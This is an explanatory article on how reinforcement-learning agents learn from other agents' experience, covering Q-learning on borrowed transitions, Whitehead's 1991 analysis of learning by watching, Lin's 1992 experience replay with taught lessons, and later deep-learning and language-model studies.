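# Sharing Experience Between Reinforcement-Learning Agents

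## How an agent can learn from experience it did not have

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most agents learn only from their own trials, but an agent can also apply its learning rule to a record of what another agent saw, did and received, as if the experience were its own. Researchers tried this in small simulated worlds in the early 1990s and now do it with large language models.

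Agents share experience because rewards can be rare and exploration slow or resource-intensive, so one agent may already have found a success that another would need many attempts to reach. Sharing requires communication, and the shared data can mislead because they reflect another agent's habits and sometimes its abilities. In *Learning Beyond What You Sample*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained two language models separately on the same kind of problem. The larger model solved 47.9% of the problems on which the smaller one had failed in all eight attempts, and the smaller solved 18.7% of those on which the larger had failed completely, so each had successes that could help the other.

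### States, actions and rewards

In the standard model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent observes the state and chooses an action, then receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to the next state. The reward and next state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Such a world is called a Markov decision process. One step of experience (a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state) is a transition. A sequence of transitions from a start to an end is an episode, though some older papers use that word for a single step.

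A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. To compare policies, the agent adds up future rewards, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. The expected value of a state is the discounted total the agent expects from that state onward. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An agent with correct Q-values doesn't need to plan further, because the best action in any state is the one with the highest Q-value.

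### One update, on a borrowed transition

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way to find those values without knowing the world's probabilities beforehand. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After a transition from state s, by action a, with reward r, to next state s′, it changes a single entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

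The first two terms in the brackets, the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action b available in the next state, add up to a new estimate of the action's value. The whole bracket is the temporal-difference error, which is the new estimate minus the old one. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference the agent closes in each update.

Suppose that two delivery robots are learning the same building. The source agent, the one that had the experience, moves forward in a corridor, pays 1 point for the effort (a reward of −1) and arrives at a door. It sends this transition to the receiving agent, which has never moved forward in that corridor and whose table holds only an initial guess of 2 for doing so. The receiving agent does know the door from visits by another route: its table gives 10 for opening it and 4 for turning back. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the new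 entry for moving forward in the corridor is

$$2 + 0.5\,[-1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 2] = 5.$$

If the agent replays the transition, which means applying the rule to it again, the entry rises to 6.5, then to 7.25, and so on towards 8. The receiving agent has now changed its estimate for an action it has never taken. The source agent supplied only the step, and the figure of 10, which estimates the value of what follows, came from the receiver's own table.

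### Why it does not matter who chose the action

Now suppose the source agent reached the door and then turned back. The calculation stays the same, because the rule uses the best action at the door, not the action the source agent took next. This is off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from actions that another policy chose.

On-policy methods evaluate the policy that produced the data. One such method, Sarsa, has almost the same update as Q-learning, but uses the value of the next action actually taken instead of the maximum over possible next actions. Given the source agent's two steps, Sarsa would compute a fresh estimate of −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6 and raise the entry only from 2 to 2.3. This is a reasonable step towards the corridor's value for a robot that turns back at doors, but it is far too low for a robot that would open the door.

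Experience from a different policy causes more trouble for methods that keep one value per state rather than one per action. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, describes an agent whose current policy picks a very good action in some state. If the agent replays a few transitions in which it took a bad action in that state, the state's value drops, even though the agent would no longer take that action. A table of Q-values avoids this problem because the bad result lowers only the entry for the bad action. A method that evaluates its current policy therefore needs a correction. It can skip transitions that its policy would be unlikely to produce, as Lin did, or multiply each update by an importance weight, which corrects for how likely the receiving agent was to take the source agent's action.

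The proof that Q-learning finds the right values also supports learning from another agent's transitions. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, imagine a game played with a deck of cards, each of which records one transition and its learning rate. To take an action in some state, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and plays on with only the cards below. On tails, the search continues, and a player who reaches the bottom collects the initial guess of the action's value. The entries in the Q-table are exactly the best values achievable in this game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and probabilities approach those of the real world. The cards don't record which agent made the move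 and don't have to form a continuous sequence, so the deck can include transitions from other agents.

The theorem requires that the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, that the values be stored in a look-up table, and that the experience include every action in every state infinitely often. The last condition matters for sharing because a source agent that always takes the best route supplies experience of only one action per state. The receiving agent must get the rest another way, usually by exploring. Replaying old experience will not supply the missing actions. As Watkins and Dayan point out, an agent that replays the same sample endlessly learns the best policy for that sample, which may not be the best policy for the world.

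### What makes another agent's transition valid

A transition borrowed from another agent must be a true sample of the receiving agent's own environment, which means it must meet four requirements.

The dynamics must be the same for every agent, meaning that a given action in a given state leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, whichever agent takes it. Even an agent that replays its own past depends on this, and Lin warns that old experience can become irrelevant or harmful if the laws of the environment change. Such change is normal when several agents learn in a shared world. Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2008), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the next state depends on the actions of all the agents, so each agent's learning problem changes as the others learn. For example, a robot's record of a clear run down a narrow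 corridor may apply only when the other robot stays out of it. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, set this difficulty aside by assuming that the agents do not interact. Their example is an office with three robots that can occupy the same spot and never need the same resources.

The receiving agent must also be able to interpret the source agent's states, so the two must either describe the world in the same way or have a mapping from one description to the other. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) describes experiments in which simulated hunters chase prey across a grid. Tan notes that hunters with different ranges of sight could still exchange episodes if each could interpret the other's.

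The receiver must also be able to perform the action. If it cannot, Q-learning will still record a value for that action, and the maximum in the update will pass the value back to the states that lead there. The agent then heads for states whose value depends on an action it cannot take. Price and Boutilier observe that the two agents do not need identical abilities, as long as the learner can do what the other agent actually did in the state in question. Papers call agents homogeneous when they match and heterogeneous when they differ, but they don't always mean the same kind of difference. Price and Boutilier mean differences in the available actions, while Buşoniu and colleagues mean differences in the learning algorithms.

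Finally, either the two agents must share a reward function, or the receiver must compute its own reward for the borrowed step. Suppose moving down the corridor gives the receiving robot a reward of −3 instead of −1 because its battery is weaker. It can replace the −1 in the borrowed transition with −3 and get 2 + 0.5 × [−3 + 9 − 2] = 4, which is a correct update even though the experience came from an agent with different rewards. The agents therefore don't need the same goals, but similar goals help because the source agent then spends its time in the parts of the world that the receiver will need to know.

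### Valid data and neural networks

All this holds when an agent stores its values in a table. Most agents today have far too many states for that and use a neural network to estimate the values instead. Adjusting the network's estimate for one state also shifts its estimates for others, so an agent can learn a bad policy even from valid transitions.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained two Q-learning agents with the same network design on the same batches of transitions in the same order, but only the active agent chose the actions. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from the data its active partner learned from. After 100 million steps, the two agents disagreed about the best action in more than three quarters of the states, on average.

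The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the passive agent's data has gaps. An active agent that overrates a rare action will eventually try it, see the poor result and lower its estimate. A passive agent may overrate a different action, but it can't try that action while it learns from the active agent's play, so the error remains until the passive agent has to act on it. Ostrovski and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that errors build up because each agent learns from its own earlier estimates. They had the passive agent learn from the active agent's estimates instead, which barely narrowed the performance gap between the two. They also copied a trained agent, froze the original and kept training the copy on the original's play. The copy started out equally good but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. The passive agent did improve when the active agent took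 more random actions, as one would expect if gaps in the data are to blame.

Agents that learn a model of the world and then practise inside it have the same problem. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied such agents on 31 tasks in simulated robotics and simple games in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. Agents that learned only from another agent's recorded experience tended to reach states that the record did not cover, where their models were wrong.

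An agent can overcome the problem with experience of its own, but how much it needs is uncertain. Ostrovski and colleagues found that a training mix with 10% to 20% of the passive agent's own transitions narrowed the gap substantially, and an even mix removed it. Chen and colleagues restored full performance with new trials equal to 6% of the borrowed dataset, using a schedule that adapted to the model's errors. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) had ten agents pool all their data, so each agent produced a tenth of what it learned from. In most of 55 Atari games, the individual agents did worse than a single agent that had generated the same total amount of data alone. The three percentages measure different things (a share of each training batch, an addition to a finished dataset, a share of a common pool), so they don't establish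 a general rule. Still, the results show that a small share of an agent's own experience is much better than none, although a tenth was too little for the pooled agents.

### Other things that agents can pass on

Transitions and episodes are the main subject here, but agents can also share other things, and each requires something different of the receiver.

The most immediate thing an agent can share is what it currently perceives. One of Tan's agents, a scout, sends a hunter the location of prey it sees, and the hunter uses this to choose its next move. This gives the hunter a fuller view of the present state but no past experience, so it must still learn what to do in that state.

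Advice on a single action is closer to teaching. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a form in which an experienced agent advises a novice on demand, and the suggested action overrides the one the novice would have chosen. Because the novice carries out the action itself, the resulting transition reflects its own abilities and reward, so it is valid experience for the novice. Bad advice wastes a step or does damage in the world, but it does not put a false transition into the novice's memory.

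Agents can also share what they have already learned, either as a whole policy or as a table of Q-values. The receiver may copy it, average it with its own, or consult it when choosing an action. This saves the receiver from learning from raw steps, but Tan restricts the exchange of policies to agents of the same kind. The restriction makes sense because a Q-value combines the source agent's rewards, discount factor and abilities in one number. The receiving robot with the weak battery could correct a borrowed transition by changing −1 to −3, but it could not correct a borrowed Q-value because it would not know how many corridors had gone into the total. Sharing a policy can also require more communication. An episode takes a few numbers per step, whereas a policy takes an entry for every state and action at each exchange, which is a lot of data when the table is large or the exchanges are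 frequent.

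## Learning by watching: Whitehead's analysis of 1991

Agents that can use each other's transitions should learn faster, but how much faster depends on how long each would have taken alone. *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Whitehead, 1991) analyzed that time for a Q-learning agent that starts with no knowledge and is rewarded only at its goal. Such an agent can spend most of its time looking for the first reward, and other agents can shorten that search.

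### Searching for the first reward

In Whitehead's tasks, entering the goal state earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0. The agent's Q-table starts at zero. Until the agent reaches the goal, each update computes 0 + α[0 + γ × 0 − 0] = 0, so the table doesn't change. Since all actions have the same value, the agent picks among them at random. The first success changes only the entry for the final step, and later visits carry the value back towards the start one step at a time. The time needed to reach the goal once is therefore a lower limit on the time needed to learn the whole path.

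To calculate that time, Whitehead tracks only the agent's distance from the goal, counted in steps along the shortest route. This reduces the search to a random walk along a line, but only if the odds of getting nearer are the same everywhere. He therefore defines a homogeneous state space, in which actions have deterministic results and the agent can always reverse a step with a single action. No state is more than k steps from the goal. Among states closer than k, the number of actions that lead one step nearer is constant, as are the numbers that lead one step further away and that leave the distance unchanged. At distance k, the actions that would otherwise lead away leave the distance unchanged.

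Let p be the chance that a random action brings the agent one step nearer, and q the chance that it takes the agent one step further away. Let h_d be the average number of steps the agent needs to get from distance d to distance d − 1 for the first time. At the outer edge each attempt succeeds with probability p, so h_k = 1/p. Anywhere closer, a step away costs the agent a return trip from d + 1 to d, after which it still has to get from d to d − 1:

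$$h_d = 1 + q\,(h_{d+1} + h_d) + (1-p-q)\,h_d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_d = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{q}{p}\,h_{d+1}.$$

An agent that starts i steps from the goal has to make i such crossings. Adding them up, with r = q/p and q different from p, gives the expected search time:

$$T = h_1 + \dots + h_i = \frac{1}{q-p}\left[\,r^{\,k-i+1}\,\frac{r^{\,i}-1}{r-1} - i\,\right].$$

The table applies this to a goal 10 steps off, in a space where every step changes the distance except at the outer edge. (For even odds, the same recursion gives i(2k − i + 1).)

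| Chance of stepping away | Average steps, greatest distance 20 | Average steps, greatest distance 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 310 | 710 |
| 0.55 | about 2,500 | about 146,000 |

The goal is equally close in both columns, but the agent can wander farther from it in the deeper space. When the agent is more likely to step away from the goal than toward it, each extra layer multiplies the time a detour takes, and the search time grows exponentially with k. Whitehead expects this to be common. For example, a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random will mostly make moves that are useless or set it back.

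Search time can grow exponentially with depth without growing exponentially with the number of states. If each action in a state leads to a different neighbour, a homogeneous space with more actions leading away from the goal than toward it must widen with depth, like a tree with the goal at its root. Each layer holds q/p times as many states as the one inside it, so search time grows only about as fast as the number of states. Whitehead also states a stronger result for spaces that widen slowly, where search time grows exponentially with the number of states. Such spaces can be homogeneous with these odds only if several actions in a state lead to the same neighbour.

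The result also depends on the reward. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a lone learner's problem becomes tractable after a simple change to the task's rewards or to the initial table. In the version they analyse in *Exploration with and without a Map*, the agent loses 1 point for every action and the table still starts at zero. Actions it has tried then look worse than those it has not, so it favours untried actions. In a space of n states, the agent reaches the goal within order n³ steps, and no method for an agent that starts without knowing what its actions do has a better worst-case order. Whitehead's explosion therefore applies to agents that receive no signal before the goal, not to trial and error in general. But n³ still grows with the size of the space, so even this learner could gain from a demonstration.

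### What watching adds

In Whitehead's remedy, Learning By Watching, the agent correctly recognises the state, action and reward of every other agent at every time step, and updates its Q-table as if each experience were its own. The other agents do not have to teach it, or even notice that it is watching.

Whitehead's Theorem 14 concerns n naive agents that all watch each other. Their expected time to learn an optimal path exceeds its minimum by O(1/n), or at most a constant divided by n. Together the agents collect n transitions per time step, and each agent updates its table with all of them. The time cannot fall below the minimum because some agent has to walk the path, which takes at least i steps regardless of n.

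More recent theorems prove a similar gain for federated Q-learning, in which agents learn separately and combine their Q-tables from time to time. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) shows that the number of samples each agent needs falls in proportion to the number of agents. *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (2024) shows that the gain holds if the agents' environments are identical or the agents communicate at every step, but can disappear if the environments differ and communication is rare. These results concern the number of samples needed to learn accurate values, which is a different problem from finding a first reward.

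For that problem, Whitehead warns that naive watchers may still need time exponential in the depth of the space. Until one of them reaches the goal, every transition they exchange has a reward of zero and changes nothing, so they search independently. If each step has a 0.55 chance of leading away from the goal, an agent that starts 10 steps from it in a deep space has about a 13% chance of reaching it before drifting off. A few dozen agents would probably include one that succeeds early. The chance falls to 1.8% from 20 steps and about 0.03% from 40, so the group would have to grow exponentially with the distance to keep the search short.

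A skilled role model removes this difficulty. In Theorem 15, the role model repeatedly solves the same task by the shortest route while a naive agent watches and makes its own attempts. The first demonstration gives the watcher a positive value for the final step, the second gives it one for the step before, and so on. Ten demonstrations of a ten-step path, or 100 steps of watching, are enough to give every step a positive value, whatever the greatest distance k. Whitehead summarises the time as linear in the length of the path. If the watcher applies a one-step update in the order it sees the steps, the time is closer to the square of the length, but either way it does not depend on the size of the space.

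The theorem also requires restarts. When acting on its own, the watcher may wander into regions that the role model never visits, where its table still holds only zeros and it moves at random again. Whitehead therefore ends each attempt after a fixed number of steps and starts a new one. The role model shows only one action per state, but that is enough here because the watcher needs only one good path. Unseen actions also start with a value of zero, so they do not look better than they are.

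In Whitehead's other mechanism, the external critic, a mentor watches the learner and, on some steps, rewards it for an optimal action or penalises it for any other. The learner keeps a fading average of this feedback in a separate table and chooses the action with the highest sum of Q-value and average feedback. The search time is then at most proportional to the number of states, and is independent of the size of the state space if the learner can undo its mistakes or start again. This requires little of the learner, but the critic must be both skilled and attentive. Poor criticism biases the learner towards bad actions, whereas a learner that watches others can learn even from clumsy behaviour because it also sees the poor results.

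### Can a watcher read actions and rewards?

Whitehead concedes that perfect recognition is too simple an assumption, but reports similar results when he relaxes it. The difficulty of recognition depends on what the watcher has to recognise.

Actions are the easier part to infer in a simple world. If every action has a certain and distinct result, an observer can tell what an agent did from two successive observations. For example, a robot that was in the corridor and is now at the door must have moved forward. Price and Boutilier later built agents that learn from mentors whose actions are hidden. In ordinary video, however, much of what changes between two frames is unrelated to the action.

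*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on four simulated movement tasks. The researchers trained two networks together. One compressed the difference between two frames into a short code, and the other predicted the second frame from the first frame and the code. On clean video, the code captured the action well after they removed a step that restricted it to a fixed set of values. With moving backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colours, the method did worse than simply imitating the few examples that had action labels. Using true action labels for 2.5% of the data while learning the codes raised performance 4.2-fold on average, to 44% of what an imitator achieved with every label.

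*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure. The second network has to predict the whole next frame, including background changes that can't be predicted from the first frame. The code has to carry those changes too, which leaves less room for the action. Other agents' movements are one source of such changes, so the problem is especially hard for a watcher in a crowd, the situation Whitehead imagined.

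Rewards are harder to infer because they may leave no visible trace. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) have each agent learn to predict its own reward from its own transitions, then apply that model to the transitions of others. They wanted agents to care about each other's outcomes, not to copy each other's skills, but a watcher would need the same reward estimates. In two of three cooperation games, the best agents of this type matched agents that saw the true rewards. In the third, where the reward model was weakest, agents that saw the true rewards collected more total reward. But Whitehead's naive watcher has never reached the goal, so a model trained on its own experience would predict zero reward even when the role model succeeds.

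An agent can also do without the reward and trust the expert. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners on a 10-by-10 grid that saw an expert for ten episodes and then worked alone for ten more. Some learners added a fixed bonus to the Q-value of each action they saw the expert take. They matched the expert's performance while it was there and kept that level after it left. Other learners moved towards the expert's position instead. For those using plain Q-learning, performance collapsed once the expert had gone, falling below that of agents that had always been alone. The bonus works because the expert is good, so a watcher that rewarded itself for copying Whitehead's naive agents would learn their mistakes.

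### Deep agents beside a teacher

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019) gave the watcher much less information than Whitehead had. Their learner was a neural network trained with a standard method, and some versions had a memory of earlier observations. It shared a maze with a teacher that knew where the goal was, but it saw the teacher only as a moving part of the scene. It did not receive the teacher's actions or rewards, or update on the teacher's transitions. It learned only from its own reward, which included nothing for following the teacher.

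The first maze had two rooms, and the goal could be in any of their eight corners. When the learner could see the goal, the teacher made no difference to how fast or how well it learned. When the goal was hidden, the learner eventually found shorter routes with the teacher than without. This advantage grew as Borsa and colleagues added rooms. In the largest of these mazes, learners without a teacher sometimes failed to find the hidden goal, while those with a teacher, having practised in the smaller mazes, succeeded almost from the start.

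The learner's strategy was to get close to the teacher and follow it. This also worked in a nine-room maze without further training, but the learner found out little about the maze. When Borsa and colleagues removed the teacher, the learner waited in its starting room. They fixed this by hiding the teacher more and more often during training, until the learner could manage alone.

Several variations show that the learner was using information and not just copying movements. It often moved diagonally, which the teacher could not do. When the two agents had opposite rewards for two identical-looking fruits, a learner with memory watched which fruit the teacher headed for and took the other. In another test, neither agent knew which fruit was good, but the teacher changed colour after eating, which revealed its reward. The learner learned to wait for the teacher to eat first and then go straight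 to the good fruit. A simulated four-legged robot also reached its goal earlier in training with a teacher present, although the two sometimes collided and it ended up no better than a robot trained alone.

### Watching without a first reward

Borsa's teachers usually knew or revealed something that the learner could not see. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an expert that is only more skilled also helps, and found that ordinary deep agents mostly fail to benefit. Like Whitehead's lone learner on its random walk, they have no reward to learn from. If a novice watches an expert open a door but earns nothing itself, its total reward is zero, and its learning rule multiplies every policy change by that total.

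Their remedy is to make the novice also predict what it will see next. This requires it to anticipate the expert's movements, so it can learn from watching even when it receives no reward. Ndousse and colleagues tested this in a game where agents had to visit three goals in a hidden order, with a penalty of 1.5 for each mistake. Agents trained alone, and agents that saw experts but made no predictions, all learned to stop after the first goal. In most of the five training runs with prediction, the novices ended up better than the experts, because they let an expert take the penalties while finding the order and then followed it. The remaining runs failed completely, so the method was unreliable. When three quarters of later training took place without experts, one agent trained with prediction also became better at working alone than agents that had only ever trained alone.

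Hiding the expert has since become a training method. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) calls it expert dropout. The expert disappears for part of an episode, so the agent has to remember what it saw.

Success in mazes has not carried over easily to richer worlds. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) trained agents in a Minecraft-like game with 22 possible achievements. Agents averaged 15.44 achievements when they could not see the experts, 14.44 when they could, and 15.44 when they could and also had the prediction task. These differences were within the margin of error. But the experts averaged only 15.84, so agents had little to gain by watching them. Agents did benefit from each other in another way, because over 90% of the time, the crafting table they used had been built by another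 agent.

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, came closer to Whitehead's conditions by letting agents read a peer's last action and its reward directly. Ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown average rewards. Agents following a simple hand-written rule earned more when the rule included choosing a peer to watch than when it did not. Three language models earned 30% to 52% less reward per token of text when they could watch peers than when they worked alone, although only the largest drop was statistically significant. Some ran out of tokens while deciding whom to watch.

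Once good options were visible, the group stopped trying others. Bad copying was not the cause of the drop, since in the model where performance fell most, the copied option was better than anything the agent had found for itself in 93% of comparable cases. Whitehead's naive agents cannot stop searching for this reason before their first reward, because they have nothing worth copying until then, and his 1/n rate relies on all n of them continuing to search. Jha and colleagues tried to restore that search by blocking observation in 15% of turns and requiring an untried option, but the watching groups still did not outperform the solo ones.

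## Replaying a teacher's lessons: Lin's agents of 1992

Whitehead showed that an agent with no knowledge may search almost indefinitely for its first reward. Lin cited this result as a reason to give agents a teacher. In his experiments, the teacher takes over the agent's controls and completes the task while the agent records the states, actions and rewards, so the agent doesn't have to watch anyone. Lin calls this record a taught lesson, and the agent learns from it just as it does from its own past attempts.

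Because the teacher acts through the learner's own body, the lesson meets all the requirements for valid borrowed experience. The learner doesn't have to guess actions from video or infer rewards, so Lin's experiments show how much a few demonstrations help when the learner has no trouble interpreting them.

### Experience replay

Ordinary Q-learning uses each transition for one update and then discards it. Lin considered this wasteful, since some experiences are rare and others, such as collisions, do damage. His agents store their transitions and feed them to the learning rule again later, a technique he called experience replay. Replay spreads the effect of a reward through the agent's estimates without new trials. In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks*, Lin (1993) adds that replay refreshes what a network has learned about places the agent has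 not visited for a while.

In his main experiment, the agent followed this routine after every episode:

1. Store the episode, keeping only the latest 100.
2. Pick some stored episodes at random, with a preference for recent ones. The number picked falls from 12 to 4 as training goes on.
3. Pick each taught lesson with a probability that falls from 0.5 to 0.1.
4. Go through each picked episode from its last transition to its first, applying the learning rule to each. Skip any transition whose action the current policy would hardly ever take.

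When the store is full, the newest episode is about 20 times as likely to be replayed as the oldest, because older episodes contain more bad choices. Replay works the same way whoever produced the episodes, so peers can replay each other's, as Tan's hunters did a year later, and language models can train on another model's attempts.

### Why the agent replays backwards

Suppose a taught lesson has three steps along a corridor, with a reward of 1 for the last step and 0 for the others. The learner starts with a Q-table of zeros, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. In backward replay, it updates the last step's Q-value first, to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The middle step now leads to a state worth 0.5, so its Q-value becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The first step's Q-value becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.101.

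In forward replay, the learner updates the first two steps while the values of all later steps are still zero, so the first pass changes only the last step's value. The reward takes three passes to affect the first step.

| Replay | First step | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, 1 pass | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Forward, 2 passes | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Forward, 3 passes | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
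| Backward, 1 pass | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| Backward, 3 passes | 0.405 | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Correct values | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Whitehead's watcher learned from each step in the order it saw them, so it needed ten demonstrations to carry a positive value back along a ten-step path. Backward replay needs just one, but each step gets only 45% as much value as the step after it, so after one pass the first of ten steps would have a Q-value of about 0.0004. That is enough to break a tie between actions in a table, but a neural network's ordinary estimation errors would be larger than this value, so the agent has to replay the lesson several times.

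Lin's later robots carried values back faster by using more of what actually happened in the recorded episode. If step t earned reward r and led to state s′, the target for its Q-value was

$$R_t = r + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\max_b Q(s',b) + \lambda R_{t+1}\right].$$

With λ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. With λ = 1 the target is the discounted total reward from the rest of the episode, and one backward pass through the corridor gives 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5. This total depends on what the teacher did next, so a good move gets too low a value if the teacher then dawdled. Lin mostly used λ = 0.7, but switched to 0 wherever the current policy would hardly ever take the next recorded action. With ten taught lessons, a robot learning to drive through a doorway reached a set standard after 65 trials with this setting and 280 with λ = 0 throughout.

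### Why the agent skips some actions

Lin's agents choose actions at random but favour those with higher Q-values. The probability of action a in state s is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}},$$

where T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. The Q-learning agents skipped a stored transition if this probability was below 1%. Early in training, with T = 1/20, an action that competes with one alternative falls below that line when its Q-value is about 0.23 lower. By the end, with T = 1/60, a gap of 0.08 is enough.

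A network needs this filter because each adjustment also shifts its estimates for other states, which doesn't happen in a table. If an agent keeps replaying the time it walked into an enemy in a passage, it may also lower its estimate for walking down a similar passage with no enemy in it. Lin's Q-learning agents did badly without the filter. Thresholds of 10%, 1% and 0.1% gave similar results, so the exact cutoff for excluding nearly hopeless actions wasn't important.

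Lin also tested agents that keep one value per state and a separate policy. Replayed mistakes harm these agents more, so they needed a much stricter threshold of 20%. He also tried using the probability of the recorded action as an importance weight, but this worked less well than the threshold.

If the learner wrongly believes that an action is hopeless, the filter discards the taught lesson that would correct this belief. Lin still recommended filtering taught lessons as well, unless the teacher's actions are known to be optimal. The teacher's actions were nearly optimal in his main experiment, so he did not filter the taught lessons there.

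Even a correct lesson can mislead an agent that replays it too often. Lin gives the example of an action that brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time and none otherwise. An agent that has experienced only the outcome without a penalty and replays it many times will learn to treat the action as harmless. Lin limited this risk by replaying the lessons less often as training went on.

### Two lessons in a survival game

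Lin's main test was a survival game on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent has to collect 15 pieces of food while four enemies chase it at 80% of its speed. It starts with 40 units of energy, loses one per move and gains 15 from each piece of food. The reward is 0.4 for eating, −1 for dying and 0 for everything else. The agent sees only its surroundings, through 145 inputs to a neural network.

Lin compared eight agents. Four used Q-learning and four used the method with one value per state. Within each group, one agent had no extras, one had replay, one learned a model of the world for planning, and one had both replay and two lessons from a teacher. Lin made the lessons by playing the game himself in a layout he had chosen for its instructive situations, and he collected all the food both times. He ran the comparison 7 times, each with 300 random environments for training and 50 for testing.

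The study had an easier and a harder version. In the easier one, the agent moved north, south, east or west, and the same network served all four directions by rotating its inputs, so anything the agent learned about food to the north applied to food in every direction. In the harder one, the agent moved forward, back, left or right and had a separate network for each action, so it couldn't transfer lessons between directions in this way.

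Teaching added almost nothing in the easier study, where replay alone already worked well. In the harder study it noticeably sped up learning but did not significantly change final performance. According to Lin's thesis, the Q-learning agent in the harder study needed 200 games to reach an average of 8 pieces of food without extensions, 80 games with replay, and 60 games with replay and teaching. Most of the gain therefore came from reusing the agent's own experience. The further gain of 20 games from teaching is uncertain, since Lin tested the agents only once every 20 games. Lin had reported in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1991) that the extensions often improved final performance too, but the 1992 experiments did not confirm this for teaching.

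One likely reason for the small effect is that food was easy to find by chance, so the agents hardly faced Whitehead's problem. Another is that the lessons couldn't convey everything the teacher knew. The best agent, which had replay and teaching, collected all 15 pieces of food in only 39.9% of 8,000 new environments and averaged 12.1 pieces. With the same limited view, Lin usually got all 15, because he planned a few moves ahead and remembered where he had seen food. The agent's network had almost no information about the past, so it could not learn when to go back for food that was out of sight.

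### A robot that would not touch its charger

Teaching helped much more on a task where success by luck was unlikely. Lin (1991), in *Programming Robots Using Reinforcement Learning and Teaching*, trained a simulated robot to navigate and recharge itself. To dock, it had to line up with the charger and drive into it hard enough to make a tight connection. Without a teacher, the robot soon learned to avoid obstacles, so it never touched the charger or learned to dock. After one lesson it could learn the task, and after four it learned quickly.

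The rewards in Lin's thesis, which repeated the experiment, help explain why. Docking earned a reward of 100 and a collision brought a penalty of 10, so driving into something was worth trying only if the chance of docking was better than about one in eleven. A robot that had only hit walls had no evidence that the chance was that high, but a lesson gave it an example of contact that earned a reward.

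In the repeated experiment, Lin made the robot's choices more random, and the untaught robot failed completely in only 2 of 7 runs. In the others, it improved suddenly after a few lucky successes and often ended up as good as the taught robots. Lin thought that with thousands of trials and enough exploration, a robot would probably reach the same level however much teaching it had received, in which case a lesson mainly saves search time.

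The other tasks fit this explanation. To reach a modest standard at driving through a doorway, the robot needed 280 trials without teaching, 20 with three lessons and 10 with ten lessons. Teaching helped less with wall following, where the robot received rewards at almost every step, and five lessons were hardly better than two.

### Valuing the teacher's actions instead of copying them

Lin argued that replaying a demonstration differs from copying it. An imitator learns which action the teacher took in each situation. It needs examples of most situations it will meet, has to ask for help in new ones, and can't be expected to outdo its teacher. This last limit is a particular problem when people teach robots, because the two sense different things and the best action for one may be wrong for the other. A replaying agent uses the demonstration as evidence of what each action leads to. If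 the teacher's action leads somewhere bad, the agent lowers its estimate of that action's value, so even a poor demonstration can be useful.

In the corridor, suppose the teacher reaches the last step, backs up once, and then walks forward to the reward. The imitator then has one example of each action in that position and no basis for preferring either. For a learner with correct Q-values, going forward is worth 1 and backing up is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the learner goes forward.

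Lin's experiments don't settle the matter because they include no imitator for comparison. The lessons in his survival task were also nearly optimal. The lessons for his robot were further from optimal, and the robot still found nearly optimal paths, but only after 300 trials of its own.

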